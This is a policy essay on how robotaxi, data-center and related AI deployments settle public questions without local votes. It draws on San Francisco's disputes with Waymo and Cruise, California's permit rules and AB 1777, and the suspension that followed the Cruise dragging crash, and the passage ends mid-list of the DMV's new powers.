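# How private AI deployments reshape public infrastructure without a public decision

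## How a private deployment becomes a public choice

Companies now run artificial intelligence in places that everyone shares. Robotaxis carry paying passengers through several American cities with no human driver. Delivery robots travel on sidewalks, and cameras with AI software read the license plates of passing cars. Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, draw electricity from the same grid as nearby houses. These are private ventures, but each partly settles a question that a city council, state legislature or utility regulator would ordinarily decide, such as how much of a street should go to buses, what may be built next to a neighborhood, whether the police should have a record of where people drive, or who pays for a new power line. Often no such body has voted on the question by the time the cars or buildings arrive.

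### Costs that land on bystanders

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the transaction that caused it. In December 2025, a blackout darkened traffic lights across part of San Francisco, and robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped in the road. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* includes a transcript of a call to the city's complaint line from someone who had been stuck at one intersection for almost 15 minutes because a Waymo was blocking the bus. Waymo's customers had chosen to hire the car, but the bus passengers had not agreed to any of this, and Waymo's fares did not account for their delay.

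Stalled vehicles delay buses more than cars because a bus cannot easily get around them, as transit advocates pointed out in Planetizen's *Driverless Cars Blocking Buses, Traffic in San Francisco* (2023). The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and trains, described how the delay spreads in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a letter to state regulators about a rival robotaxi firm. Passengers on the blocked bus lose time, as do those waiting farther along the route, and then buses along the whole line bunch together with long gaps between them. The agency cited a case study of its Market Street subway, where one 15-minute delay can cause two and a half hours of congestion. A bus line probably recovers faster, because trains in a tunnel cannot overtake one another.

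Externalities can also be good. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, pedestrians are safer without paying for it. Firms have little reason to count either good or bad externalities, which is the textbook argument for having a public body weigh them.

### Who normally decides

In the United States, that public body depends on the subject. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces safety standards for new vehicles. States are responsible for licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability. NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II* confirmed this division for driverless cars in 2016. Cities manage their streets and use zoning to control what people may build where. State utility commissions set the electricity rates of the private utilities they oversee, while many cities that own their utility set its rates themselves.

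Driverless cars don't fit well into a system where the federal government regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers, because the software is both part of the vehicle and the driver. The National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, a joint letter with groups of mayors, counties and highway officials, proposed that the federal government regulate how firms design and build the car, and that states and localities regulate how it operates on the road, whether a person or a computer makes the decisions. Congress has not adopted that division or any other. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) described the roles as blurred, with federal, state and city governments all adding rules.

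### Preemption

Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. Congress can do it to states, and states can do it to cities. *The TNC Regulatory Landscape* (2017), a report by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) on ride-hailing firms such as Uber and Lyft, explains how it works in California. The state constitution gives each city the same power as the legislature to regulate private businesses within its limits, as long as the city's ordinances do not conflict with state law. The legislature can forbid cities to regulate an activity, or it can set statewide rules so complete that they leave no room for local ones.

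The argument for preemption is strongest where vehicles cross borders. NHTSA (2017) told Pennsylvania legislators it wanted a consistent national framework instead of "a patchwork of incompatible laws", and an opinion piece, RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), gave the example of a driverless truck going from Arizona to Florida. Judging whether software drives safely also takes engineers and crash data that federal and state agencies can afford but most small towns cannot. A local veto can also lead to deaths. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, a city that keeps them out will have more crashes than it would with them, and some of the people hurt will be visitors who had no vote there.

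Critics object that the people who bear the burdens lose their say. In 2015, Ohio's legislature put a state commission in charge of ride-hailing and in effect barred cities from applying their taxi rules to it. The law did not require wheelchair-accessible cars. According to *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*, from the advocacy site Wheelchair Travel, Uber and Lyft offer no wheelchair-accessible service anywhere in the state, and no Ohio city can require them to. Cities can also lose access to information. California's utilities commission, which regulates Uber and Lyft, collects reports from both firms on where and how much their drivers work. In 2017 it declined to give those reports to San Francisco's city attorney, according to SFCTA.

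"No vote" overstates it a little, since city residents also vote for governors and state legislators. But they do lose a vote in a smaller body, where a blocked bus line would matter to most of the members. The arguments for preemption also seem to me to justify less of it than its advocates suggest. The truck to Florida needs uniform rules much more than a taxi that stays in one city. Engineers can establish whether a car is safe, but not whether a downtown street should carry more taxis or more buses. And preemption replaces local rules with better ones only if the higher government writes them.

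Some supporters of local control have a stake in the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that labor groups had used arguments for local control, together with fears about jobs and safety, to help stall bills in at least eight states. Some of those groups represent people who drive for a living.

### Three ways round a public vote

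The simplest way for a private deployment to become a public choice is for no law to forbid it. Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated driving, points out in a primer on federal policy that firms can lawfully deploy driverless cars under existing federal statutes, and that Congress has never passed a law specific to automated driving beyond some minor funding provisions. Smith adds that general safety statutes still apply to the cars. But when no law forbids a deployment, the firm can start, and a government that objects must find the time, votes and legal authority to stop it.

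Elsewhere, a higher level of government has approved the deployment. In June 2013 the taxicab administrator of Los Angeles ordered Uber, Lyft and Sidecar to stop operating, although the state commission had already authorized all three, Auto Rental News (2013) reported. Uber's spokesman responded by citing the company's agreement with the state. A government had made the decision, but at the state level, where Los Angeles was one city among hundreds.

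Officials can also agree to a project in confidence, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them or others to reveal the project's details or the firm behind it. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, found that local officials had signed such agreements in four of seven large data-center projects pending in that state. According to The Frontier, some agreements in Oklahoma even forbid officials to reveal that discussions are taking place. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reported that the practice is common across the country.

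In The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*, officials in Calvert County, Maryland, defend secrecy agreements as a standard part of economic development and stress that the public keeps its access to information once a project enters formal review. Their legal point is fair, but residents and even county officials in Texas told The Texas Tribune that they often learn of a project too late to try to stop it. Projects can also stay secret without a contract. Officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, signed no such agreement and still worked for months on a $12 billion data center before announcing it.

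### Uber and the business plan that needs a new law

Some firms enter these gaps deliberately. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for starting a business whose plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. Such a firm knows from the start that the law is unclear or hostile, whereas ordinary lobbying protects a business that is already legal. Pollman and Barry note that the text of the law need not change, since a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule is enough for the firm.

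Uber's first years in California show how a service can spread while regulators are still deciding how to respond. The state sent Uber a notice to stop in 2010. By October 2012 Uber was operating in nearly a dozen cities, and regulators were hesitating to fine the ride-hailing firms while holding what they called productive conversations with them, according to Claims Journal (2012). Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer argued that state certification did not apply to Lyft because its drivers were "community members" in their own cars. A month later, CPUC (2012), a press release from the California Public Utilities Commission, announced citations of $20,000 each for Uber, Lyft and Sidecar, for failings that included having no proof of liability insurance on file.

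The firms kept operating. In 2013 the commission's enforcement staff signed settlements that let all three continue while the commission wrote new rules. That September, CPUC (2013) created a legal category, the "transportation network company", that fitted what they were already doing. Uber reported in 2015 that its San Francisco trips were bringing in $500 million a year, or about $20,000 every twenty minutes.

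Uber put more pressure on other governments. According to Pollman and Barry's 2016 draft of the article, when Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote in. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to restrict the firm in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait, followed by a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan for the time being. Pollman and Barry describe the aim of such tactics as growing "too big to ban".

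They do not think this is all bad. Some laws benefit a small, organized group and cost everyone else too little for them to bother objecting. Limits on the number of taxis seem to be an example. A firm can break such a law's hold by making it easy for riders to complain. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law journal, argues that such lawbreaking offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback.

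This feedback leaves out people who are affected but aren't customers. Uber could summon its riders because they had its app on their phones. People who bear an externality are not parties to the transaction, and no one sends passengers on a delayed bus a similar prompt. The method is therefore better suited to fighting rules that hurt customers than to protecting bystanders.

Driverless cars also depended on new law from the start. Pollman and Barry classed Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, as regulatory entrepreneurship because the business could not succeed unless states opened their roads to it. In May 2014, four states and the District of Columbia had laws specific to driverless cars. In April 2024, Kentucky became the twenty-fifth state with a deployment law.

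### Why data centers belong here

Although a data center stands on private land and doesn't block traffic, it belongs with robotaxis and cameras because it is the physical part of AI and uses land, air and power that other people share. The developer often needs the local government to rezone the land, which means changing the uses allowed on it. Generators or turbines on the site put exhaust into the neighbors' air. The utility may have to build lines and power plants to serve the new customer, and unless regulators prevent it, households that have never used a chatbot can end up paying part of the cost.

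A data center can be large relative to the city that hosts it, and so can the revenue it brings. Meta is building a complex the size of 12 football fields in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed a data-center site so that it could collect a 2% fee on the facility's electricity use, and expects $100 million over 25 years. Only Sand Springs gets that money, but any rise in power rates would affect customers across the utility's whole territory.

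Local governments also have a different role with data centers. Cities with robotaxis tend to complain that the state left them no decision to make, but a city or county often holds a decisive zoning vote on a data center. The complaint then comes from residents who suspect that officials had decided before anyone else heard of the project.

### How to tell whether accountability worked

Permits, fines, lawsuits, council votes and canceled contracts are all ways for somebody outside a firm to hold it to account. Their existence proves little, as the $20,000 citations suggest. Four questions get closer to whether a mechanism worked:

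- Did it change what the firm did?
- How fast?
- Did the change last, or did the activity move elsewhere?
- Who was able to trigger it?

California did not get Uber to stop operating, but about three years after its first notice to the company, it imposed requirements for insurance, vehicle inspections and driver background checks. Those rules were still in force in 2017, and only the state could have imposed them in that form.

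In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco, with two of its staff in the front seats of each, but without the permit that the state's motor vehicle department said it needed. After a week the department revoked the registration of all 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). The department had changed the firm's conduct about as quickly and effectively as a regulator can. But that power belonged to the state, not to the city whose streets the cars had used, and the testing continued. Uber told CNNMoney that it was excited to have the support of Arizona's governor (CNNMoney, 2016, *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*). People who lived along the new routes had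 no permit hearing where they could object.

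## San Francisco's robotaxis, approved by the state over the city's objections

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs approval from two state agencies, but not from the city where its cars will drive. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicles and issues three permits: one for testing with a person behind the wheel, one for testing without one, and a deployment permit for running driverless cars for the public. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The commission had issued citations to Uber and Lyft in 2012 and written rules to fit them a year later. State Senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, has been trying to change this arrangement since 2024. His office has described it as a "split and insufficient oversight system".

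Under the DMV's 2018 rules, a company had to tell local authorities in writing where and when it would test, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for state legislators. A city could not refuse the cars. It could file a protest with the commission against a company's application, but the commission could overrule it.

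### The vote of August 2023

San Francisco's transit agency objected to Cruise, explaining how one stalled car delays a whole bus line. In January 2023 the county transportation authority also asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to charge for rides throughout the city. Its letter cited 911 calls about cars that had stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes, some for a few minutes and some for hours. The authority thought the calls captured only a fraction of the stops, since most calls came late at night, when few people were around, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

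The reported failures clustered on downtown streets, bus and bike routes, and the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes. Those streets also have the most people around to call in a failure, which weakens the clustering as evidence. By August 2023, the fire department had also logged dozens of cases that year in which driverless cars obstructed its crews, for instance by driving into an emergency scene.

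Waymo and Cruise answered that their cars don't drink, text or fall asleep, and that their safety record compared well with that of human drivers. On August 10, 2023, after hours of public comment, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for rides at any hour across the city. Commissioner John Reynolds, who had once worked as a lawyer for Cruise, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he voted yes because he believed the technology could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, thought the commission knew too little about interference with emergency crews and wanted to wait for better information.

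The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The companies and the majority talked about crashes, where delay could lead to more deaths if the cars were safer, while the city had mostly documented obstruction. Even excellent safety data would not have resolved the city's complaint, because a robotaxi can block a bus lane for an hour without hurting anyone or appearing in a crash report.

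Within days of the vote, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. Cruise lost its driverless permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept its approval. The city attorney had asked the commission to reconsider, and in December 2023 the city sued over Waymo's approval, but Waymo kept operating. The commission approved a further expansion for Waymo in March 2024, and by September 2025 the company was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

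### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's approximately 1,000 robotaxis in the city were soon approaching traffic lights that had gone dark.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. The trouble started because Waymo had also programmed them, as a precaution, to ask for a confirmation check at dark lights, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The request goes to remote assistance staff, who advise a car when its software is unsure what to do. They don't drive the car. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, they send it a signal about the safest action, and the software normally carries on driving.

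One broken traffic light produces only a few of these requests. On December 20, cars encountered dark traffic lights in several neighborhoods at once, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars that got no answer stayed where they were, often at an intersection or in a traffic lane, with their hazard lights blinking.

The Assembly Transportation Committee reported that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a similar figure as a number of cars, but it is almost certainly a count of stops, because the fleet was not that large. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and city first responders moved at least two of the cars.

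At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and held up firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Mayor Daniel Lurie telephoned Waymo's chief executive that night and asked the company to take its cars off the road, and it complied. No public agency had ordered it to. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow-truck operators said they had spent hours clearing cars. The phone call worked faster than most formal mechanisms do, but it depended on the mayor being able to reach the chief executive and on the chief executive agreeing.

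Waymo attributes the long stalls to a backlog of requests for remote assistance. Outside specialists suspected that lost cell service also played a part, since the blackout knocked out cellular networks and a car without a signal cannot contact remote staff. Waymo did not explain at the time why cars stayed stuck for so long. Its main change was a way to send instructions to the whole fleet at once, so that in a regionwide outage it can tell the cars how to handle dark traffic lights. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". That should shorten the queue, but it helps much less if the phone network has failed and the message cannot reach a car.

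Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the federal highway safety agency, disputed that this was a freak event, saying that California "loses power all the time". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, called it a preview of an earthquake and suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials.

### What Waymo would not disclose

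At a conference in January 2026, the utilities commission asked Waymo about the blackout. Waymo's representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". He declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets.

The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on March 2. By then city officials had a figure for the stoppages from Waymo's data. Waymo apologized, and Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, accepted full responsibility for the "communication gaps" that evening. The company had given its emergency-hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Both sides agreed that firefighters should not be moving robotaxis. Pat Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, described a Waymo that had entered an area it was supposed to avoid, so a firefighter had to stop working at the scene and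 deal with the car in person.

But Waymo still would not tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The staffing figure is the most important for a city planning for the next outage, because the ratio of staff to cars largely determines how long the queue for help gets. Koopman later estimated that Waymo had a few dozen remote assistants. If he is right, a hundred cars needing help at once would be enough to overwhelm them.

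Since the DMV revised its regulations in April 2026, companies must report every "vehicle immobilization", including how many minutes it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. Before that, the department had learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. The definition covers only a car that cannot continue driving and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it away. On a plain reading, it would have included the 63 retrievals on December 20 but not the other 1,500 or so stops, in which the car waited and eventually drove on.

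### AB 1777

Public-safety officials in San Francisco had been asking the state for help since well before the blackout, and in 2024 the Legislature responded with a law known as AB 1777. It left the power to admit or exclude robotaxis with the state and gave local police and fire crews some tools for dealing with the cars. Its main duties fell due on July 1, 2026:

- A company must run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. The DMV's rules require a person who knows the car's situation to pick up within 30 seconds.
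- Certain cars must carry a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside one can talk to the remote staff.
- Remote staff must be able to immobilize a car, and responders must be able to move it or have it moved.
- Emergency officials can send a company a geofencing message, which marks an area on the map that its cars must leave or avoid.
- Police officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law.

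KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* pointed out that driverless cars had in effect been exempt from traffic tickets, because officers write them to drivers. Under the new procedure in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can leave a notice of noncompliance where the car keeps its registration papers. The company itself then has to forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous.

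Human drivers are fined for a ticket and have their licenses suspended after enough of them, but a notice to a robotaxi company carries no set penalty. A company that fails to forward a notice to the DMV can lose its permit, but the law does not specify what happens to one that forwards many. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly committee could not tell how an officer would check that the notice had arrived.

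There is a case for sending notices instead of fines, since a $200 fine means little to Alphabet, while a software correction changes how every car in the fleet behaves. According to the Miami Herald, the DMV says it will review each notice, investigate if necessary and decide what the company must fix. The notices are therefore about as effective as the DMV's follow-up, which police officers and residents have little means of checking.

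San Francisco warned the DMV about several of these weaknesses in June 2025, when its transit agency, police and fire departments submitted joint comments on the draft rules. SFMTA (2025) asked that issuing a notice be as easy as writing an ordinary ticket, and objected that the draft form required long narrative answers in very little space. It also asked the DMV to collect citations from speed and bus-lane cameras. Under the draft, a geofence would last until the agency that set it remembered to clear it, and the city objected that the law let officials set an end time at the start. The letter also noted that the draft didn't require companies to report whether they answered emergency calls within 30 seconds, and six months later a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

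Since July 2026 the law has given emergency crews a phone line with a deadline, and the DMV now requires companies to include notices in the data they report. The law does not provide for fines. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department's April 2026 regulations, not the notices, gave it the power to limit a company by type of road. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee.

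The money San Francisco does collect comes from parking tickets, which the city can issue without a driver. Waymo's cars received 589 in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and nearly that many again in 2026 by mid-July, according to city data reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) put total fines since January 2025 at $957,008, or about $115 a ticket and $50,000 a month. That is around five cents per Waymo ride in California, and somewhat more if only rides in San Francisco are counted. The tickets have not stopped violations from increasing as the service has grown.

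### July 4, 2026

Three days after the new emergency duties took effect, the cars jammed again. Large crowds had come to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Many left through the Presidio, a former army post at the foot of the bridge with few roads in or out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos got stuck there and tow trucks had to remove some. One robotaxi carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt.

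A line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, which feeds one of the Presidio's roundabouts. The company confirmed that some of its cars had run out of battery in the traffic but did not say how many. People nearby also reported losing cell service, a problem specialists had worried about in December. Even a phone line answered within 30 seconds is of limited use if a car has a dead battery and the nearest tow truck is stuck in the same traffic.

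Waymo's contribution to the gridlock is harder to establish. Uber blamed its competitor in a letter to the supervisors, citing data that at 9 p.m. two-thirds of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, twice the share during the previous year's Fleet Week air show. That shows how bad the traffic was, but not what caused it. More people than expected had driven into the city, and the bridge closure removed one way out. The supervisors' president, Rafael Mandelman, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things that led to a bad night" (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). He still wanted state regulators to consider keeping the cars off the streets during major events.

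Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, that by the end of the July 4th show, Waymos were stuck in travel lanes and had brought traffic to a standstill. He asked the state for rules on major events and emergencies, more openness toward local agencies, and a principle of "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl and World Cup games in the city (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

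On July 28, Mayor Lurie bypassed the state and endorsed a bill in Congress on how autonomous vehicles deal with first responders. Its sponsor was Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies south of the city. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, called this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image. Two public failures in seven months had led Lurie to seek federal action, but he still had no authority over the cars.

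### The bills for local control

Cortese had tried to provide that authority in 2024. *California bill seeks to slow rollout of robotaxis* (He, 2024) reported that the first version of his bill, SB 915, would have given cities and counties the final say over whether robotaxis could operate. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, pushed for the bill. The Teamsters (2024) announced that San Francisco's supervisors had passed a resolution supporting it that March, just as the commission was approving Waymo's latest expansion.

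By May the bill had shrunk to cover only cities of 250,000 people or more, around fifteen in the state. It let them pass ordinances on robotaxi services to protect public health, safety and welfare. The Senate approved it 26 to 9. It then went to the Assembly Transportation Committee, whose staff wrote that it would create "unnecessary local control" and might encourage "policing for profit", with cities treating the cars as a source of revenue. The committee proposed amendments that Cortese said would have gutted the bill, GovTech reported, and he canceled its hearing on June 17. AB 1777, which had come before the same committee two months earlier, became law that year.

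The industry's main argument was that a patchwork of local rules would make it very hard to operate. This argument has some force because robotaxi service areas spread across city limits. If San Jose had banned the cars while its neighbors allowed them, rides would have had to stop at the city limits. Still, California's taxis have long worked under city-by-city permits, which are inconvenient but workable. A narrower bill could also have met the objection by leaving the driving rules to the state and letting cities set conditions for particular streets, events and emergencies. The worry about profit looks weak given the parking figures, since $50,000 a month is a small incentive for a city of San Francisco's size.

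Cortese's next attempt, SB 1246, dropped the idea of letting cities decide whether the cars may operate and instead set statewide standards for emergencies. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the cities' association in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, explained that existing law did not require a company to send anyone when its car blocked a street. Under the bill, a company would have to tell local dispatchers where its affected cars were and send a technician to any it could not recover remotely. The DMV would have until July 2028 to publish guidelines on how quickly the technicians should arrive. According to CalMatters, traffic and parking officers would count as emergency officials for these purposes.

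SB 1246 would also let cities fine companies whose cars interfere with first responders, according to SEIU 1021, a union that backed the bill and campaigns for rideshare drivers who compete with Waymo. The Senate passed the bill 27 to 9. The Assembly passed it in late summer 2026, after the Presidio jams, and the Legislature sent it to the governor, according to an announcement from Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Cities could then penalize one kind of harm after it happened, but the state would still control how many cars a company runs and on which streets.

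### San Diego asks before the cars are everywhere

In January 2026, when Waymo was planning to start service in San Diego later that year, the board of the city's transit system called on the Legislature and governor to restore local control, including a right for communities to vote on whether driverless cars may operate. The board also decided to file formal protests with the commission and the DMV, the Times of San Diego (2026) reported, as San Francisco had done three years before.

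Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported that on September 14 the San Diego City Council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars can operate. The vote had strong labor backing. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Councilmembers Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert planned to appear that afternoon with transportation workers and union leaders. Elo-Rivera, who chaired the transit system's taxi committee, had earlier accused companies of wanting to "quietly replace people with machines". The council's concern was therefore partly about jobs, which the DMV's permits and AB 1777 do not address.

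The resolution is a request and does not require any company to change anything. One item on the transit board's January list did not depend on the Legislature. The board wanted to keep driverless cars from serving travelers at San Diego International Airport, where a local authority controls the curb.

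## Cruise, Waymo and the limiting of state permits

San Diego's council can only make requests, but the DMV can take a company off the road by withdrawing its permit. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and Cruise never again carried passengers without a human at the wheel. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let the rest of Waymo's service continue. The DMV rewrote its rules between the two orders, which explains much of the difference.

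### The crash at Fifth and Market

Late on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Market Street in downtown San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but still struck her at almost 19 miles an hour, then stopped.

The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after that kind of collision, so the robotaxi set off toward the curb with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour, before stopping. She survived with serious injuries, and Cruise later settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an alert human driver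 would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

Cities usually want robotaxis to pull over, and San Francisco had spent that year complaining about cars that stopped in traffic lanes. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 deployment rules, still requires companies to explain how a car whose system fails will move a safe distance from traffic, as far as practicable. Pulling over is appropriate when a sensor has failed, but it is dangerous when the car has not detected a person underneath it.

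### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise met the DMV and other agencies the next day and played video from the car. According to the DMV, the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video, and received it on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting.

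Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers concluded that Cruise staff had meant to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. They were more critical of the staff for not mentioning the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees knew about before the meetings on October 3. The staff in those meetings relied on the video to show it. Cruise also showed reporters footage that ended before the dragging, and it never corrected its first public account, which said the car had braked hard to soften the impact.

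Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise had paid for the review, and its conclusion looks generous given that, ten months later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission, which had let Cruise expand its service only that August, suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Cruise could still test with a driver in the car.

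The DMV took 11 days to act after it received the full video, which it had lacked for the ten days before that. Cruise carried passengers throughout, in cars that would have responded the same way to a similar collision.

### Fines of about $2.1 million

The fines came later, and each was for what Cruise had failed to tell a regulator.

- **June 2024, $112,500.** The utilities commission approved a settlement over its charge that Cruise had misled it by omission. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
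- **September 2024, $1.5 million.** NHTSA, the federal highway safety agency, fined Cruise because its crash reports had omitted the dragging. Cruise also agreed to file extra reports on its operations and a plan to improve its compliance.
- **November 2024, $500,000.** This was a criminal fine under an agreement with the Justice Department, which deferred prosecution for the false report as long as Cruise kept to the terms.

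The fines add up to about $2.1 million. GM reported losing more than $700 million on Cruise in the three months that ended two days before the crash, so the fines equaled less than seven hours of losses at that rate. The suspension, by contrast, had immediately stopped Cruise's California business.

### Why General Motors gave up

Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other city, although California's order did not apply there. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to correct how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

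The DMV ended Cruise's driverless service in California. Cruise itself decided to halt service nationally, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust, and its managers left at least as much because the company had omitted the dragging from its account as because of the crash. If, on October 3, Cruise had described the dragging, it might still have lost its permits, since the DMV had also found the cars unsafe. But it would probably have kept more of its managers, and it would not have had to answer for a false report.

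GM decided to stop funding robotaxis on December 10, 2024, almost 14 months after the DMV suspension. In between, GM put another $850 million into Cruise, Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers in several cities, and Uber agreed to offer its cars. This suggests that the suspension had not already ended Cruise's business. GM cited the time and money needed to build up the business and an increasingly competitive market. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year by stopping. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their own driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022, although no regulator had suspended it.

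But the competition was partly a result of the suspension. While Cruise was off the road, Waymo's paid rides grew to more than 150,000 a week, so by the end of 2024 GM faced the cost of catching up with a rival that had once been Cruise's equal in San Francisco. Most likely, GM ended Cruise because of the cost, and the lost year made that cost look hopeless. Nobody can know what GM would have decided without the suspension, though it was already losing money at that rate before the crash.

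### Restrictions short of suspension

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV wanted fewer Cruise cars on the road. The rule then in force, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. So the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed. A regulator that can only shut a firm down will either hesitate to act on a moderate problem or have to rely on the firm's cooperation.

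The DMV published a draft of new rules for comment in April 2025, revised it twice and adopted it a year later. Its announcement, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), described powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather. The adopted text lists the restrictions in slightly different terms. The DMV may:

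- cut the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area;
- shrink the conditions in which the cars may drive, for instance by district, type of road or weather;
- shorten their hours;
- require a test driver or support staff in the car.

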